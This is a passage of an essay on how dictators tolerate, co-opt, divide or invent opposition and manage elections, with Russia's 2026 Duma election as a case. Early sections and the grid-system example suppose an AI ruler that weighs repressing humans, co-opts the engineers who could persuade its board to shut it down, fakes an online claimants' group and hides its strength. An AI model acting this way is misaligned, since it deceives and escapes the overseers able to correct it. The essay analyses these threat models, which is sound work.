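concession + (risk under toleration × loss) < cost of repression + (risk under repression × loss).

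"Loss" is what the ruler would lose by falling from power, set here at 100. "Risk" is the chance of falling.

| Ruler | Toleration | Repression | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human dictator | 5 + (6% × 100) = 11 | 8 + (5% × 100) = 13 | Toleration |
| An AI that still depends on people | 1 + (2% × 100) = 3 | 8 + (5% × 100) = 13 | Toleration |
| An AI that no longer depends on people | 1 + (2% × 100) = 3 | 0.5 + (1% × 100) = 1.5 | Repression |

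The human dictator tolerates his opponents, even though repression would be slightly safer, because prisons cost him more than concessions do. If his loss from losing power were 300, he would be indifferent between repression and tolerance, and if it were higher, he would repress. A dictator who expects his successors to shoot him may well have more than 300 to lose.

The AI in the second row can tolerate people more easily, because it might work out which small concession would satisfy each group and notice trouble early enough to prevent it. Repression would still be too risky, because the AI needs people to repair power lines and build computer chips, and they might respond by stopping work or switching it off.

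In the third row, machines do that work, so repression no longer deprives the AI of anything it needs, and people have fewer ways to resist. Tolerating critics harms the AI's interests no more than before, but it now harms them twice as much as repression would. This change can happen without the critics doing anything to provoke it.

The third row could change, because machines that make repression easy might also make opponents harmless. If the risk under toleration fell from 2% to 0.2%, the total loss from toleration would be 1.2, and the AI would have no reason to end it. Much then depends on how much the AI gives up by making concessions. It would lose almost nothing by letting people publish complaints, but it might lose a lot by leaving them farmland and electricity if it had other uses for those resources. Wanting such resources is the motive for the killing in *AI 2027*.

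An AI with plans for the distant future might have a loss far above 100. The small sums for concessions and police would then hardly matter, and the AI would choose whichever option carried less risk. This would make the AI in the second row more tolerant and the AI in the third row less tolerant.

### Would an AI need to know what people think?

A human dictator who tolerates critics learns things from them that his police can't tell him. An AI might need critics too, even if it could read messages, watch cameras and compare millions of people at once. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that this kind of surveillance can't solve the dictator's information problem.

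Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for calling somebody a risk. Lowering the threshold misses fewer real opponents but flags more harmless people, who then have a grievance. Suppose a system that is right 99% of the time scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people. The police can arrest everyone flagged, which makes new enemies, or ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless.

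China's Health Code app shows how such systems can cause trouble for a government. During the pandemic, it gave each person a green, yellow or red code that decided whether they could travel or leave home. Some people got a red code by mistake and couldn't find out why. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers travelling to a protest about their deposits. Nationwide protests against the lockdowns followed in November, and the government lifted most restrictions in December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

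They think better AI won't remove the problem, because real opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials send their superiors false data.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument from rarity is weaker than they suggest. They say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic, but the number of false alarms depends on the error rate. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would raise about one false alarm in the example. Political behaviour may be too changeable for anyone to predict that accurately, but this is a claim about people and not a mathematical limit. They also expect alerts to pile up because human analysts can't follow up all 10,000, but a capable AI could do so itself.

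False data comes largely from officials who want to please their superiors and companies that want to sell surveillance tools. An AI that gathered its own data would avoid some of this problem. But if it relied on other AI systems, they could mislead it, just as the factory systems in Christiano's story misled people by learning to produce good reports instead of good results.

The hardest problem to overcome would be that people hide their opinions out of fear, and more cameras may make them more afraid. Toleration has an advantage over surveillance here, because opponents who feel safe will identify themselves. If the ten real threats joined a legal party with 1,000 members, the same 99% accurate system would flag about twenty people, half of them real threats.

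An AI that still depended on people would therefore have some reason to let them speak. But a ruler needs to know about discontent only if it can hurt the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe Iran, where cameras failed to prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The government survived by using extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people. An AI with its own means of force could likewise survive without knowing who its opponents were, as the heavily repressive ruler does in Gehlbach and Luo's model.

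### Staff, rivals, promises and successors

**Human staff.** Every dictator relies on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order or stage a coup. An AI that controlled armed machines wouldn't face that risk, and neither would a small group that controlled the AI. Gandhi and Przeworski's results suggest how a ruler who needed people less might behave. Countries that got most of their export income from minerals tended to have fewer parties in the legislature, because the ruler could raise money without much cooperation from society. An economy run by AI would be a more extreme case, since even an oil state needs some workers and guards. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about governments funded by taxes on AI profits.

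For now, an AI would need people to build and repair the machines it runs on. In the invented example of the electricity grid, even technicians with no interest in politics protect the system's critics, because the system can't treat the critics so badly that the technicians walk out or obey an order to switch it off.

**Rival AIs.** Competition between AIs could protect people, at least for a time. A 2016 review by Gehlbach and colleagues describes a model of coalitions by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others. In the model, any group can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do, and nobody can make a binding promise. Suppose that humanity has a power of 3, one AI has 4 and another has 5. The two AIs could eliminate humanity together, but the stronger AI would then eliminate the weaker one, so the weaker AI refuses. Humanity has the same reason not to join either AI against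 the other, so all three survive.

If humanity's power fell below 1, the stronger AI could beat the other two combined and the balance would collapse. Binding promises would also remove humanity's protection, because the two AIs could agree to share what they took from it. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* do something like this when they merge into a single successor.

Being the strongest can also be dangerous in this model. If a member with a power of 10 joined three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the three could eliminate it together. A leading AI might therefore want to hide its strength, and tolerating its opponents would be one way to look harmless.

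**Believable promises.** An AI could let people inspect its code, but this would make its promises more believable than a human dictator's only if people could tell from the code what the AI will do. In the chief-executive scenario nobody can, so Magaloni's problem applies to the AI too. Suppose the grid system promises never to cut off the districts where its critics live. While the board can switch it off, the system has a reason to keep its word. Once people have lost that power, they have to rely on its goals. It might still keep the promise if its developers had successfully trained it to keep promises, but people would have no way to make it do so.

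Transfers of power can destabilize a dictatorship, and Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, found that parties and legislatures help regimes get through them. An AI doesn't grow old, so it has less use for institutions that manage its replacement. It also gives ambitious people less reason to be patient. A Mexican politician could stay loyal because the presidency would be free in six years, but nobody could expect to succeed the AI.

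However, AI systems get replaced by newer versions. An AI that wanted to stay in power would have to make sure its successor shared its goals, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5. It might need human researchers to help, or at least not to interfere. A company head who ruled through an AI would still grow old, and would face the same succession problems as other human rulers.

An AI could also rely on a reputation for competence, perhaps with more justification than most dictators. If it cured diseases and kept the electricity running, many people would support it without being deceived. In Guriev and Treisman's account, a ruler worries most about the informed minority that can see his failures. For an AI, this might be the few engineers and researchers able to check its work, and a smaller group is easier to buy off. A good reputation would matter less to it, though, once public support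 no longer affected its power.

### Too strong to bother or too weak to manage?

A sceptic might say that no AI would ever be in a position to manage opponents. An AI clever enough to deceive every inspector and win over every critic could probably take control directly, and wouldn't bother with committees and elections. People would notice a weaker AI's mistakes and switch it off.

This argument depends on an AI's abilities all improving together. Writing false reports and persuading officials takes software and access to people, but replacing power workers, chip factories and soldiers takes machines that somebody has to build. An AI could therefore become good at deception years before it could survive without human workers. In between, it would have the skill to manage opponents and a reason to do it. This period is short in *AI 2027* because robot factories grow very quickly, and it would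 be much longer if they grew at an ordinary pace.

The claim about weak AIs has more force. A human dictator can survive many embarrassing failures, but an AI that people can still switch off might not survive one. It would also have to keep succeeding. If the model's 2% risk applied each year, the chance of falling would be about 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. An AI that could make people permanently powerless would run a risk only once, so it would have a strong reason to stop tolerating opponents.

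However, a weak AI might get help. A minister who used it to manage opponents would bring his own police and legal powers, and could explain away its mistakes. An institution that had come to sign whatever it received might not notice those mistakes. The AI would then only need to be good enough to get past the particular people checking it.

A strong AI wouldn't need to manage anyone, but it might leave its opponents alone rather than get rid of them if they posed no danger and tolerating them took few resources. It might also serve a person who saw no reason to close the parliament, like the chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

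## How are opposition leaders won over, divided or invented?

A ruler who tolerates opponents still has to stop them from acting together. Thousands of angry people are hard to deal with one by one, so rulers usually concentrate on the few who organize them. They give posts to some leaders, let some groups into politics while shutting out others, and occasionally run an opposition group themselves.

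### Winning over

Omar Bongo ruled Gabon for more than forty years. Buckles notes in *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (2017) that by the mid-2000s Bongo's government controlled 29 of the country's 35 registered opposition parties. Paul Mba Abessole, Bongo's main opponent and a leading critic of his human rights record, became deputy prime minister and endorsed him in the 2005 presidential election.

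This kind of bargain is cheap because the ruler pays the leader instead of the followers. Suppose 10,000 people are marching for a pension rise worth 100 a year each. Meeting their demand would cost a million a year. If they won't march without the woman who organizes them, and she will settle for a committee post that costs 50,000 a year, the ruler saves 950,000 a year and her followers get nothing. The saving disappears if someone else can organize the march in her place.

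Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that the perks authoritarian legislatures give opponents matter more than the representation, which other researchers had stressed. An opposition politician who chairs a committee has opportunities to enrich himself, and in return he keeps his supporters off the streets. Reuter and Robertson collected data on who held the leadership posts in 83 Russian regional legislatures and compared it with two new datasets of opposition protests. There tended to be less protest where opposition politicians held such posts.

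Comparing regions of one country helps because they all had the same president and much the same parties. But regional leaders didn't hand out posts at random. They may have picked politicians who would have stayed quiet anyway, which would make the posts look more effective than they were. Or they may have given posts to the most troublesome parties, which would hide part of the effect. The restraint also doesn't always last, since Russia's Communist Party later defied the Kremlin.

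Counting protests is also difficult. Dollbaum's *Protest mobilization and cooptation of parliamentary opposition parties in Russia's regions*, a similar study of the demonstrations that followed Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, used a list of 547 events that named an organizer for only 44% of them. Dollbaum also counted the party supporters he could recognize in pictures of the crowds. He thinks the gaps are unlikely to distort comparisons between regions. However, a party with posts to lose has a reason to keep its name and flags out of protests, so the data might exaggerate the drop in its protests.

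Evidence from Africa is less encouraging for rulers. Buckles checked whether opposition parties protested less while they had a minister in the cabinet. Counting each party once per year, parties outside the cabinet led protests in 76 of 1,370 cases (5.5%), and parties inside it did so in 11 of 277 (4.0%). The difference is small enough to be chance. These figures therefore don't show that political appointments reduce protest by parties, although Buckles describes his work in the abstract as the first systematic evidence that they do. The figures do show that parties without a ministry rarely led protests. Buckles suggests that fear of repression may be enough to deter them, or that rulers also pay opponents in less visible ways.

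Rulers can use rewards to win votes in parliament as well as to prevent protest. *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes* examines 150,000 votes cast in Kuwait's National Assembly. Because the government itself takes part in the legislature, the study measures how often each member sided with it. It finds that economic favours and policy concessions both made members more cooperative. Voters may gain from a policy concession but get nothing from a favour to their representative.

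A ruler can grant some rewards while spending almost nothing, such as a seat in China's National People's Congress, which rarely opposes the leadership. More than 500 deputies were chief executives of companies when Truex (2014) studied what a seat was worth in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*. He compared companies that had a deputy with a group of other companies, weighted so that their finances matched before the 2008 session opened. He estimated that a seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's yearly return on assets (its profit relative to everything it owns) and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin. Truex attributes most of the benefit to reputation, because outsiders take a seat as a sign of good connections, and less to influence over policy. His method can't rule out that the Party picked executives whose companies were about to do well for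 reasons that didn't appear in their accounts.

These executives were more allies than opponents, but a ruler could reward a critic in the same way. A seat on a well-known committee might bring the critic clients and invitations. No one would need to ask him to keep quiet as long as he understood that he could lose the seat.

### Dividing

A ruler can also get opponents to hold back by deciding who may take part in politics. Lust-Okar calls the rules about who may take part the "structure of contestation". She compares Jordan under King Hussein, Morocco under King Hassan II, and Egypt under three presidents.

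In Morocco, King Hassan II let some parties compete and kept others out, notably the Islamist movement Justice and Charity. In Egypt, Gamal Abdel Nasser banned all independent parties. By Hosni Mubarak's time several were legal, but the Muslim Brotherhood never got a licence. Jordan treated its opponents more evenly. King Hussein banned political parties in 1957, and after riots in 1989 he opened politics to both secular and Islamist opponents.

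Jordan and Morocco both had long economic crises in the 1980s and 1990s. Jordan's opposition kept pressing for change as the crisis continued. In Morocco, parties and unions that had earlier used economic discontent to make demands became less willing to do so, though discontent persisted. Lust-Okar attributes the difference to how the rules affected relations between opposition groups.

A ruler might ban a radical group but let a more moderate party hold seats in parliament, on the understanding that the party won't threaten the ruler. In calm times the party can still call a one-day strike, because it controls who turns up and can send them home when the government offers a concession.

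When a king allows a moderate opposition party but bans a radical one, a worsening crisis gives the moderates more reason not to protest. More people are angry, and the banned group gains recruits. The police would crush a march that the radicals called on their own, but radicals can safely join one that the legal party has called. Once there, they may demand that the king go, which the moderates never wanted, and the king will then punish the moderates for starting the protest. If the protest succeeds, the radicals may be the main winners, and the moderates will lose their privileged position anyway.

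If the ruler has admitted all opposition groups to parliament, the radicals can call their own march without the moderates as cover. The moderates then can't prevent trouble by staying away, and both groups are safer in a larger crowd. If the ruler has excluded all of them, neither group has a place in parliament to protect, and they are again safer protesting together. In both cases, a crisis gives moderates more reason to protest.

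In an example with invented numbers, the moderate party gains 50 if a protest succeeds and loses 60 if the ruler punishes the party by taking away its seats or jailing its members. It protests if the net result is above zero.

| Whom the ruler admits | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups | (20% × 50) − (10% × 60) = 4 | (30% × 50) − (40% × 60) = −9 |
| All groups | (20% × 50) − (10% × 60) = 4 | (40% × 50) − (15% × 60) = 11 |
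| No groups | (20% × 50) − (20% × 60) = −2 | (40% × 50) − (25% × 60) = 5 |

The crisis improves the moderates' chance of success in every row, but where the ruler has admitted only some groups, it raises their risk of punishment by more.

Three countries are a small sample, and their rulers chose the rules to suit their circumstances. Moroccan secular parties may also have feared Islamists for ideological reasons, and might have avoided marching with them under any rules. But Morocco in 2011 fits the argument fairly well. The legal Islamist party, Justice and Development, stayed out of that year's mass protests, while Justice and Charity marched. Justice and Development went on to lead the government after the November election. For *Killing contention*, Badran interviewed members of the February 20 Movement, the main organizer of the protests, and concluded that reforms combined with limited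 repression divided and weakened it.

Opponents who accept office can also damage themselves. Yom argues in *Jordan and Morocco* that after the Arab Spring both monarchies began to welcome elections as a way to show that the opposition was too incompetent to govern. A party that runs ministries while the palace makes the important decisions can easily be blamed for things it had no power to change.

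Dividing opposition parties doesn't help a ruler much if people have stopped following them. As Buckles notes, the established parties were largely absent from the Arab Spring, but activists who had lost patience with them helped bring down the rulers of Egypt and Tunisia.

### Inventing

In the early 1920s, the Soviet secret police faced opponents abroad whom they could neither bribe nor arrest. Hundreds of thousands of people had fled the revolution, and some were sending agents back to organize uprisings and assassinations. The police created a fake resistance movement for these exiles to work with.

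The operation began with Alexander Yakushev, a Soviet official who had also served the tsar's government. On a trip abroad in 1921, he told an émigré that monarchists were at work inside Russia. The police found out, arrested him and persuaded him to work for them. He became one of the figureheads of the Monarchist Organization of Central Russia, a secret society that claimed supporters in the army and the government. It was called "the Trust" because it posed as a business. Some of its members were genuine monarchists who did not know that the police ran it.

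Through the Trust, the police learned who the émigrés' agents were, where they crossed the border and what they planned. They also sold false military information to foreign intelligence services. Perhaps most usefully for the police, the Trust persuaded many émigrés to wait by repeatedly telling them that a coup was coming and that terrorist attacks would only endanger it.

In September 1925, the Trust invited Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, to cross the border from Finland and meet its leaders. The police arrested him and staged a gunfight at the border so his friends would think he had run into guards by accident. The police shot him that November. A few months later, they let the émigré politician Vasily Shulgin make a "secret" tour of Russia. He wrote a hopeful book about it, which they checked before publication.

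The deception ended in April 1927, when one of the Trust's leading agents, Edward Opperput, crossed into Finland and exposed it. Polish intelligence had already concluded that a Soviet mobilization plan it got from the Trust was fake. Émigré fighters went back to violence and bombed a Communist Party club in Leningrad that June, but they had lost about five years and many of their contacts.

The tsar's police had earlier run trade unions under an official, Sergei Zubatov, and some modern rulers set up spoiler parties to take votes from real ones. An invented group has an advantage over a bribed leader, since nobody in charge of it can have a change of heart about the cause. It also takes up money and volunteers that might otherwise go to a real group. But its supporters eventually expect results, and everyone who works on it knows a secret that could destroy it. An AI that played all the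 agents itself wouldn't risk a defector like Opperput. It would have more trouble with a visitor like Shulgin, who wanted to meet people and see the country for himself.

### Who turns the offer down?

After Togo's 2010 presidential election, which international observers agreed was rigged, the opposition leader Gilchrist Olympio accepted several cabinet posts for his party from President Faure Gnassingbé. Thousands of the party's members marched against Olympio with signs reading "Down with the Traitors". The leaders of another opposition party, the Renewal Action Committee, had publicly refused a deal.

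Buckles builds a model to explain why some opposition leaders accept a ruler's offer and others refuse. A party needs activists to organize protests, and a ruler has no reason to make an offer to a party that can't threaten him. But activists hate deals with the ruler and may throw out a leader who makes one. A leader with no activists therefore gets no offer. A leader with some activists gets one and can accept it without being thrown out, while one who relies on them heavily has to refuse in order to keep his job.

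Testing this is hard because rulers make their offers in private, and a leader who refused one looks the same as a leader who never got one. Buckles used a statistical method that separately estimates the ruler's decision to offer a cabinet post and the leader's decision to accept it, using different facts about the party for each. Parties with a strong activist base were around 10% less likely to accept, and new leaders almost never did. The size of the party made little difference to whether it got an offer.

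His measure of an activist base is crude. He counted a party as having one if it had a headquarters at a street address, or a less exact address plus a phone number, email address or website. This test might pick out parties with money as much as parties with activists.

Kavasoglu (2022), in *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule*, studied the same question with data from around the world and a broader definition of co-optation. He relied on experts' assessments of how each party worked.

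| | Buckles | Kavasoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Parties covered | Opposition parties with seats in parliament in African dictatorships, 1990–2014 | 316 opposition parties with more than 5% of the vote in 63 electoral autocracies, 1970–2019 |
| What counts as co-optation | The party holds a cabinet post that year | The party joins the ruler's electoral coalition, takes a cabinet post, informally backs the ruler's election bid or supports most government policies |
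| How common it was | 296 of 1,741 party-years (17%) | 233 of 586 cases, each one party after one election (40%) |

The 17% and 40% figures differ mostly because of differences in what was counted. Kavasoglu includes quieter kinds of cooperation and leaves out tiny parties. He also counts a party as co-opted for a whole parliamentary term if it met any of the conditions at any point during that term.

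Buckles and Kavasoglu both found that parties with strong roots among ordinary members were harder to co-opt. Buckles argues that the leaders of such parties fear their own activists, while Kavasoglu puts more weight on the party's ability to survive without the ruler's help. Tanzania's main opposition party, Chadema, built around 17,000 local branches from 2012 onwards. A leader with that kind of organization has some chance of winning power or concessions without a deal, so he can demand more in return for one. In Uganda, by contrast, observers described some local branches of the Uganda People's Congress as "dormant".

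Kavasoglu also found that parties resisted better when the leader needed other people's consent. Buckles found that leaders without an activist base were about 10% *more* likely to accept a post if their party had other senior figures, such as a deputy or a secretary-general. These findings can both be true, because a deputy who wants the leader's job may give him a reason to take a ministry before the deputy replaces him, while a committee with a veto can stop him from taking one.

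According to Kavasoglu, branches and shared decision-making protected a party most when it disagreed sharply with the ruler about economics or democracy. Members of such a party presumably find a deal with the ruler harder to forgive.

Neither set of results proves that organization causes resistance. A party that takes government posts may then lose activists and close branches, so co-optation could be the cause of its weak organization. Kavasoglu partly allows for this by accounting for how often the ruler had co-opted each party before. *Opposition strategies and electoral challenges under autocracy* also points out that a visible party organization gives the ruler a clear target for repression and co-optation. Buckles's model likewise implies that a party with a moderate number of activists is vulnerable, because it is strong enough to attract an offer but too weak to make its leader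 refuse.

### Seats for some of the critics

In the invented example, the AI that runs the grid and pays benefits could try the same methods on its critics. Suppose it sets up a paid advisory panel and offers seats to the retired engineers and to the best-known candidate of the party that wants human operators back. It leaves out everyone else, including the benefit claimants.

Five members of the system's oversight board could vote to switch it off, so they are a greater threat to it than a crowd. A respected engineer who told them that the outage figures were false might change enough votes. That makes the engineers worth an offer, though in Buckles's model they would not be, because they have no activists and couldn't organize a large protest. They also have no members to answer to, so the critics who could do the system most harm are among the easiest to win over.

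They might accept for good reasons. The panel gives them better data, and they may get real faults fixed. Serving on it also makes them better known, which brings in consulting work.

Then a long power cut in January stops benefit payments, and the claimants march. Some of them want to blockade a substation. The engineers on the panel have noticed that the system's account of the power cut doesn't add up, but if they say so now, they will seem to be siding with people threatening the grid. They could lose access to the data, and the board might hold them partly responsible for any damage. They decide to raise the matter privately once things are calmer. If the system had offered seats to all its critics or to none, the engineers would have had less to lose by speaking up alongside the claimants.

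An honest system that wanted better outage figures might also set up a panel, and would probably ask the same engineers to join. If the engineers could choose their own colleagues and take raw meter readings straight to the board, they could make a shutdown vote easier to win.

The head of the claimants' association is harder to recruit. If the system offers her a seat, she has to ask her members, who have just spent a week in the cold, and she turns it down. The system could respond by inventing a second claimants' group online. Its convincing but fake members would write to the board, praising the new sixty-day appeal deadline and complaining about the troublemakers at the substation. The board would then have conflicting letters from two groups of claimants and would have to work out which group was real.

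## How can a ruler hold elections without expecting to lose them?

An opposition leader who turns down every offer from the ruler can still try to beat him at the polls. Many autocrats run that risk. In *Elections Without Democracy*, Schedler (2002) counted 58 electoral autocracies and only 25 closed ones among 151 countries outside the established Western democracies in 2001. A ruler who has prepared well seldom needs to miscount the votes, which is the best-known way to win.

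### Seven places to interfere

Schedler describes a democratic election as a chain of seven conditions. A ruler can break the chain at any of them.

| What a democratic election requires | How a ruler can prevent it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elected posts carry real power | Keep the top posts, or whole areas of policy, out of voters' reach | Guatemala's army fenced off some policy areas in the late 1980s |
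| Anyone can form a party and stand | Ban rivals or split them | Presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia wrote nationality rules that excluded their main rivals |
| Voters can find out about the alternatives | Restrict rallies, media coverage and campaign money | Mexico's ruling party exploited its access to state funds and the media |
| All adults can vote | Delete names, or demand documents that some groups lack | Mauritania drove out many non-Arabic-speaking black citizens in the early 1990s |
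| People vote without pressure | Threaten voters or buy their votes | Zimbabwe's government used systematic violence in 2000 |
| Officials count votes honestly and weigh them equally | Commit fraud, or skew the rules that turn votes into seats | A Mexican rule could give the ruling party a majority of seats for little more than a third of the vote |
| Winners take office and govern | Overrule them or remove them | Chile's army stood guard over elected governments after Pinochet |

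Most of these methods work before polling day, and many look like ordinary election law. Observers can't tell from the type of rule whom it will help. Peru's president Alberto Fujimori kept his opponents divided with an extreme form of proportional representation, a system people often recommend as fair to small parties. Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Franjo Tudjman in Croatia shrank their opponents' share of parliament with the opposite kind of rule, which favours the largest party.

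A ruler who loses one method can switch to another. When Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) came under pressure in the early 1980s, it first relied on fraud. As reforms made the count cleaner, it relied more on state money and friendly media. When the media opened up too, local party bosses tried intimidation and vote buying, mostly without success. Schedler doesn't know whether other ruling parties follow the same order, but the Mexican case is a reason not to judge an election by its count alone.

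Schedler compares the seven conditions to numbers multiplied together, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. An honest count doesn't make an election democratic if the ruler has banned every serious rival. It is hard to decide what counts as zero, since no democracy meets all seven conditions perfectly, and he accepts that borderline cases need judgement.

### What does the ruler gain?

In 1976 the PRI's José López Portillo was the only candidate on Mexico's presidential ballot. Winning without an opponent on the ballot did little to show that the party had popular support. The next year the government made it easier to register parties and reserved 100 of the 400 seats in the lower house for the smaller ones.

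The PRI still campaigned hard in elections it was sure to win. Beatriz Magaloni argued in *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) that the party wanted huge victories, with high turnout, to convince its ambitious politicians that leaving would be hopeless. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of a revered former president, left anyway and ran against it in 1988. The official result, which many Mexicans considered fraudulent, gave the PRI barely half the vote.

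Magaloni also explained why people might vote for a party they want to replace. In an invented example, the ruling party gives a village 500 a year for its clinic and roads if the village votes for it, and nothing if the village votes for the opposition. The opposition promises every village 700, however it votes. The village is too small to affect the national result, so its vote only determines whether it gets the 500 if the ruling party wins. It therefore votes for the ruling party. Every other village does the same, and the ruling party wins by a landslide even though they all want to replace it. The secret ballot doesn't prevent this, because the government only needs to know each village's total. According to Magaloni, the PRI used anti-poverty money in this way, withholding it from places that had switched to the opposition.

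In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), Alberto Simpser asks why ruling parties often cheat when they would have won anyway, cheat far more than they need to, and make little effort to hide it. He argues that they cheat to influence how people behave after the election as well as to affect the result. Officials, business owners and union leaders who see a party win by 50 points expect it to stay in power for years, so they cooperate with it. If they know the party cheated, the margin is weak evidence of its popularity, but it shows that the party can get thousands of people to cheat for it and face no consequences.

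Elections also save a ruler from choosing among his own supporters. Jennifer Gandhi and Ellen Lust-Okar's review *Elections Under Authoritarianism* (2009) describes elections as a way to divide spoils among the elite. Local notables spend their own money competing for seats that bring contracts, jobs for relatives and sometimes immunity from prosecution. Voters, who know that parliament won't change national policy, pick whoever seems best able to get them a road or a hospital bed. The losers can blame the voters instead of the ruler, and may try again next time.

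*Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2017) suggests that the experience of one unusually successful party, the PRI, helped shape the general belief that elections keep autocrats in power.

### Loyal parties and spoilers

Andrew Wilson's *Virtual Politics* (2005) describes how consultants known as "political technologists" manufactured much of the party competition in Russia and other post-Soviet states. Some were loyal parties, which criticized the government on pensions or prices but supported it on the questions it cared about. Others were spoilers, meant to take votes from other contenders.

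Rodina ("Motherland") was a spoiler, a nationalist alliance that the Kremlin helped set up before the 2003 parliamentary election to draw votes from the Communists. Rodina won 9%, while the Communists fell from 24% to under 13%. The Communists had other problems that year, including hostile television coverage, so Rodina doesn't account for the whole fall. But it did well enough to alarm its sponsors. A court removed it from the ballot for Moscow's city election in 2005, and the next year it merged into another loyal party, A Just Russia. Politicians revived the name in 2012.

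Spoilers can be much cruder. A party called Communists of Russia competes with the Communist Party of the Russian Federation, and a hurried voter may not notice the difference. In 2021 Boris Vishnevsky, a politician from the liberal Yabloko party, ran in St Petersburg against two men who had changed their names to Boris Vishnevsky and had grown beards like his for their official photographs.

### Russia's election of September 2026

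Half of the 450 seats in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, go to party lists and half to the winners of individual districts. Eleven parties qualified automatically for the September 2026 election, and only one of them, Yabloko, openly opposed the war in Ukraine.

The election commission registered Yabloko's list in July. On 7 August Rodina asked the Supreme Court to remove it, and Rodina's leader called Yabloko's members "national traitors", according to The Moscow Times' *Nationalist Rodina Party Sues to Disqualify Yabloko From State Duma Elections* (2026). Rodina alleged extremism, foreign funding and breach of copyright. Eckel's *Behind The Hobbling Of Russia's Yabloko Party* notes that the dispute also involved a children's song, doves and a photograph of Hiroshima. The court removed the list three days after Rodina announced its suit, and later rejected Yabloko's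 appeal.

Yabloko still had 135 district candidates. Meduza's *A month ago, Russia's anti-war Yabloko party was disqualified* (2026) reported that by 11 September it had lost 16 of them, mostly through lawsuits by direct competitors. In Tula, for example, Meduza's *Russia's only antiwar party loses three more candidates to court rulings* (2026) reported that a candidate from the Pensioners' Party sued her Yabloko rival over foreign securities. In the Sverdlovsk region, police detained six Yabloko candidates for displaying "extremist" symbols, mostly in old social media posts with pictures of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The charge automatically ended their campaigns. The party also said broadcasters had refused its campaign videos.

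Loyal parties lost candidates too. The election commission voted 12–1 to remove the Communist Nikolai Bondarenko, also for posting a photograph of Navalny, according to Meduza's *Russia drops Communist Party candidate from State Duma race* (2026). By early September, the Russian outlet Verstka had counted at least 36 candidates who it believed had been forced out of national and regional district races by political pressure. They included 19 from Yabloko, eight Communists, six from other approved parties and three independents, according to The Insider's *At least 36 Russian opposition candidates have been forced out* (2026).

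The final seat numbers come from Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia's new State Duma* (2026).

| Party | Official share of the list vote, 2026 | Seats, 2021 | Seats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Russia (ruling party) | 59.0% | 324 | 349 |
| Communist Party | 13.7% | 57 | 37 |
| Liberal Democratic Party (nationalist) | 9.0% | 21 | 23 |
| New People | 7.9% | 13 | 19 |
| A Just Russia | 5.4% | 27 | 17 |

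Rodina won one seat and independents won four. United Russia had more deputies than ever before, passing its 2016 record of 343, according to Meduza's *Russia's ruling United Russia party is set for a record 355 seats* (2026), which used a provisional count.

United Russia won 209 of the 225 districts with 54% of the district vote. District elections can produce results this lopsided in a democracy too. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote. The choices offered to voters are better evidence of management. The Liberal Democratic Party offered a 3% mortgage and a 20% rise in pensions, but no party on the list ballot offered an end to the war. The Supreme Court's ruling against Yabloko had in effect made the war a reserved matter.

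Yabloko had won little more than 1% of the vote in 2021, so it was no threat to the majority. By Simpser's argument, the government might still have wanted it off the ballot, because even a losing anti-war list would have produced a public count of people who opposed the war. After the election, Vladimir Putin said the result showed Russians standing firmly behind the war. Yabloko's chairman says the party would have come second, but that can't now be tested.

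Yabloko asked its supporters to spoil their list ballots. Officially, 1.4% of list ballots were blank or invalid, compared with 1.9% of district ballots, so the protest doesn't show up in the figures. Either few people took part or officials underreported the spoiled ballots. The main European observer mission might have helped settle the question, but Russia had not invited it.

The government also used open repression. In August a court sentenced Yabloko's deputy leader, Lev Shlosberg, to more than eleven years in a penal colony over his opposition to the war. Russia's managed election depended partly on such sentences, because they showed other candidates what might happen if they talked about the war.

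### Can the ruler still lose?

In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) distinguish regimes like Russia's from competitive authoritarian ones, where competition is "real but unfair". Rulers of these competitive regimes misuse state money, bully journalists and bend the rules, but opponents can campaign for power legally and sometimes win it. They counted 33 such regimes that existed in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

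In an earlier article, from 2002, Levitsky and Way set out four minimum conditions for democracy: elections are free and fair, nearly all adults can vote, the state broadly protects civil liberties such as press freedom, and elected leaders really govern. A competitive authoritarian regime breaks these conditions often enough to tilt the contest heavily towards the ruler. Under full authoritarianism, opponents have no realistic legal route to power. Schedler draws a similar line between "competitive" electoral autocracies, whose rulers are insecure, and "hegemonic" ones, whose rulers are invincible and whose elections are little more than theatre.

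Levitsky and Way listed Malaysia and Mexico in the 1990s as competitive, and the ruling parties of both eventually lost. Russia in 2026 is hegemonic. Other cases are harder to place, because a ruler who always wins may be invincible or just lucky, and he has good reason to look invincible. His own officials are often best placed to know which he is, but Magaloni's and Simpser's arguments imply that they are the people he most wants to mislead.

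### Do elections protect autocrats or endanger them?

Knutsen and colleagues tested both possibilities with data on 259 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2008. Only 10% of the years in their data included an election for the country's leader, but 35% of the 199 regime breakdowns happened in those years. About 18% of regimes that held such an election broke down that year, compared with fewer than 4% in other years.

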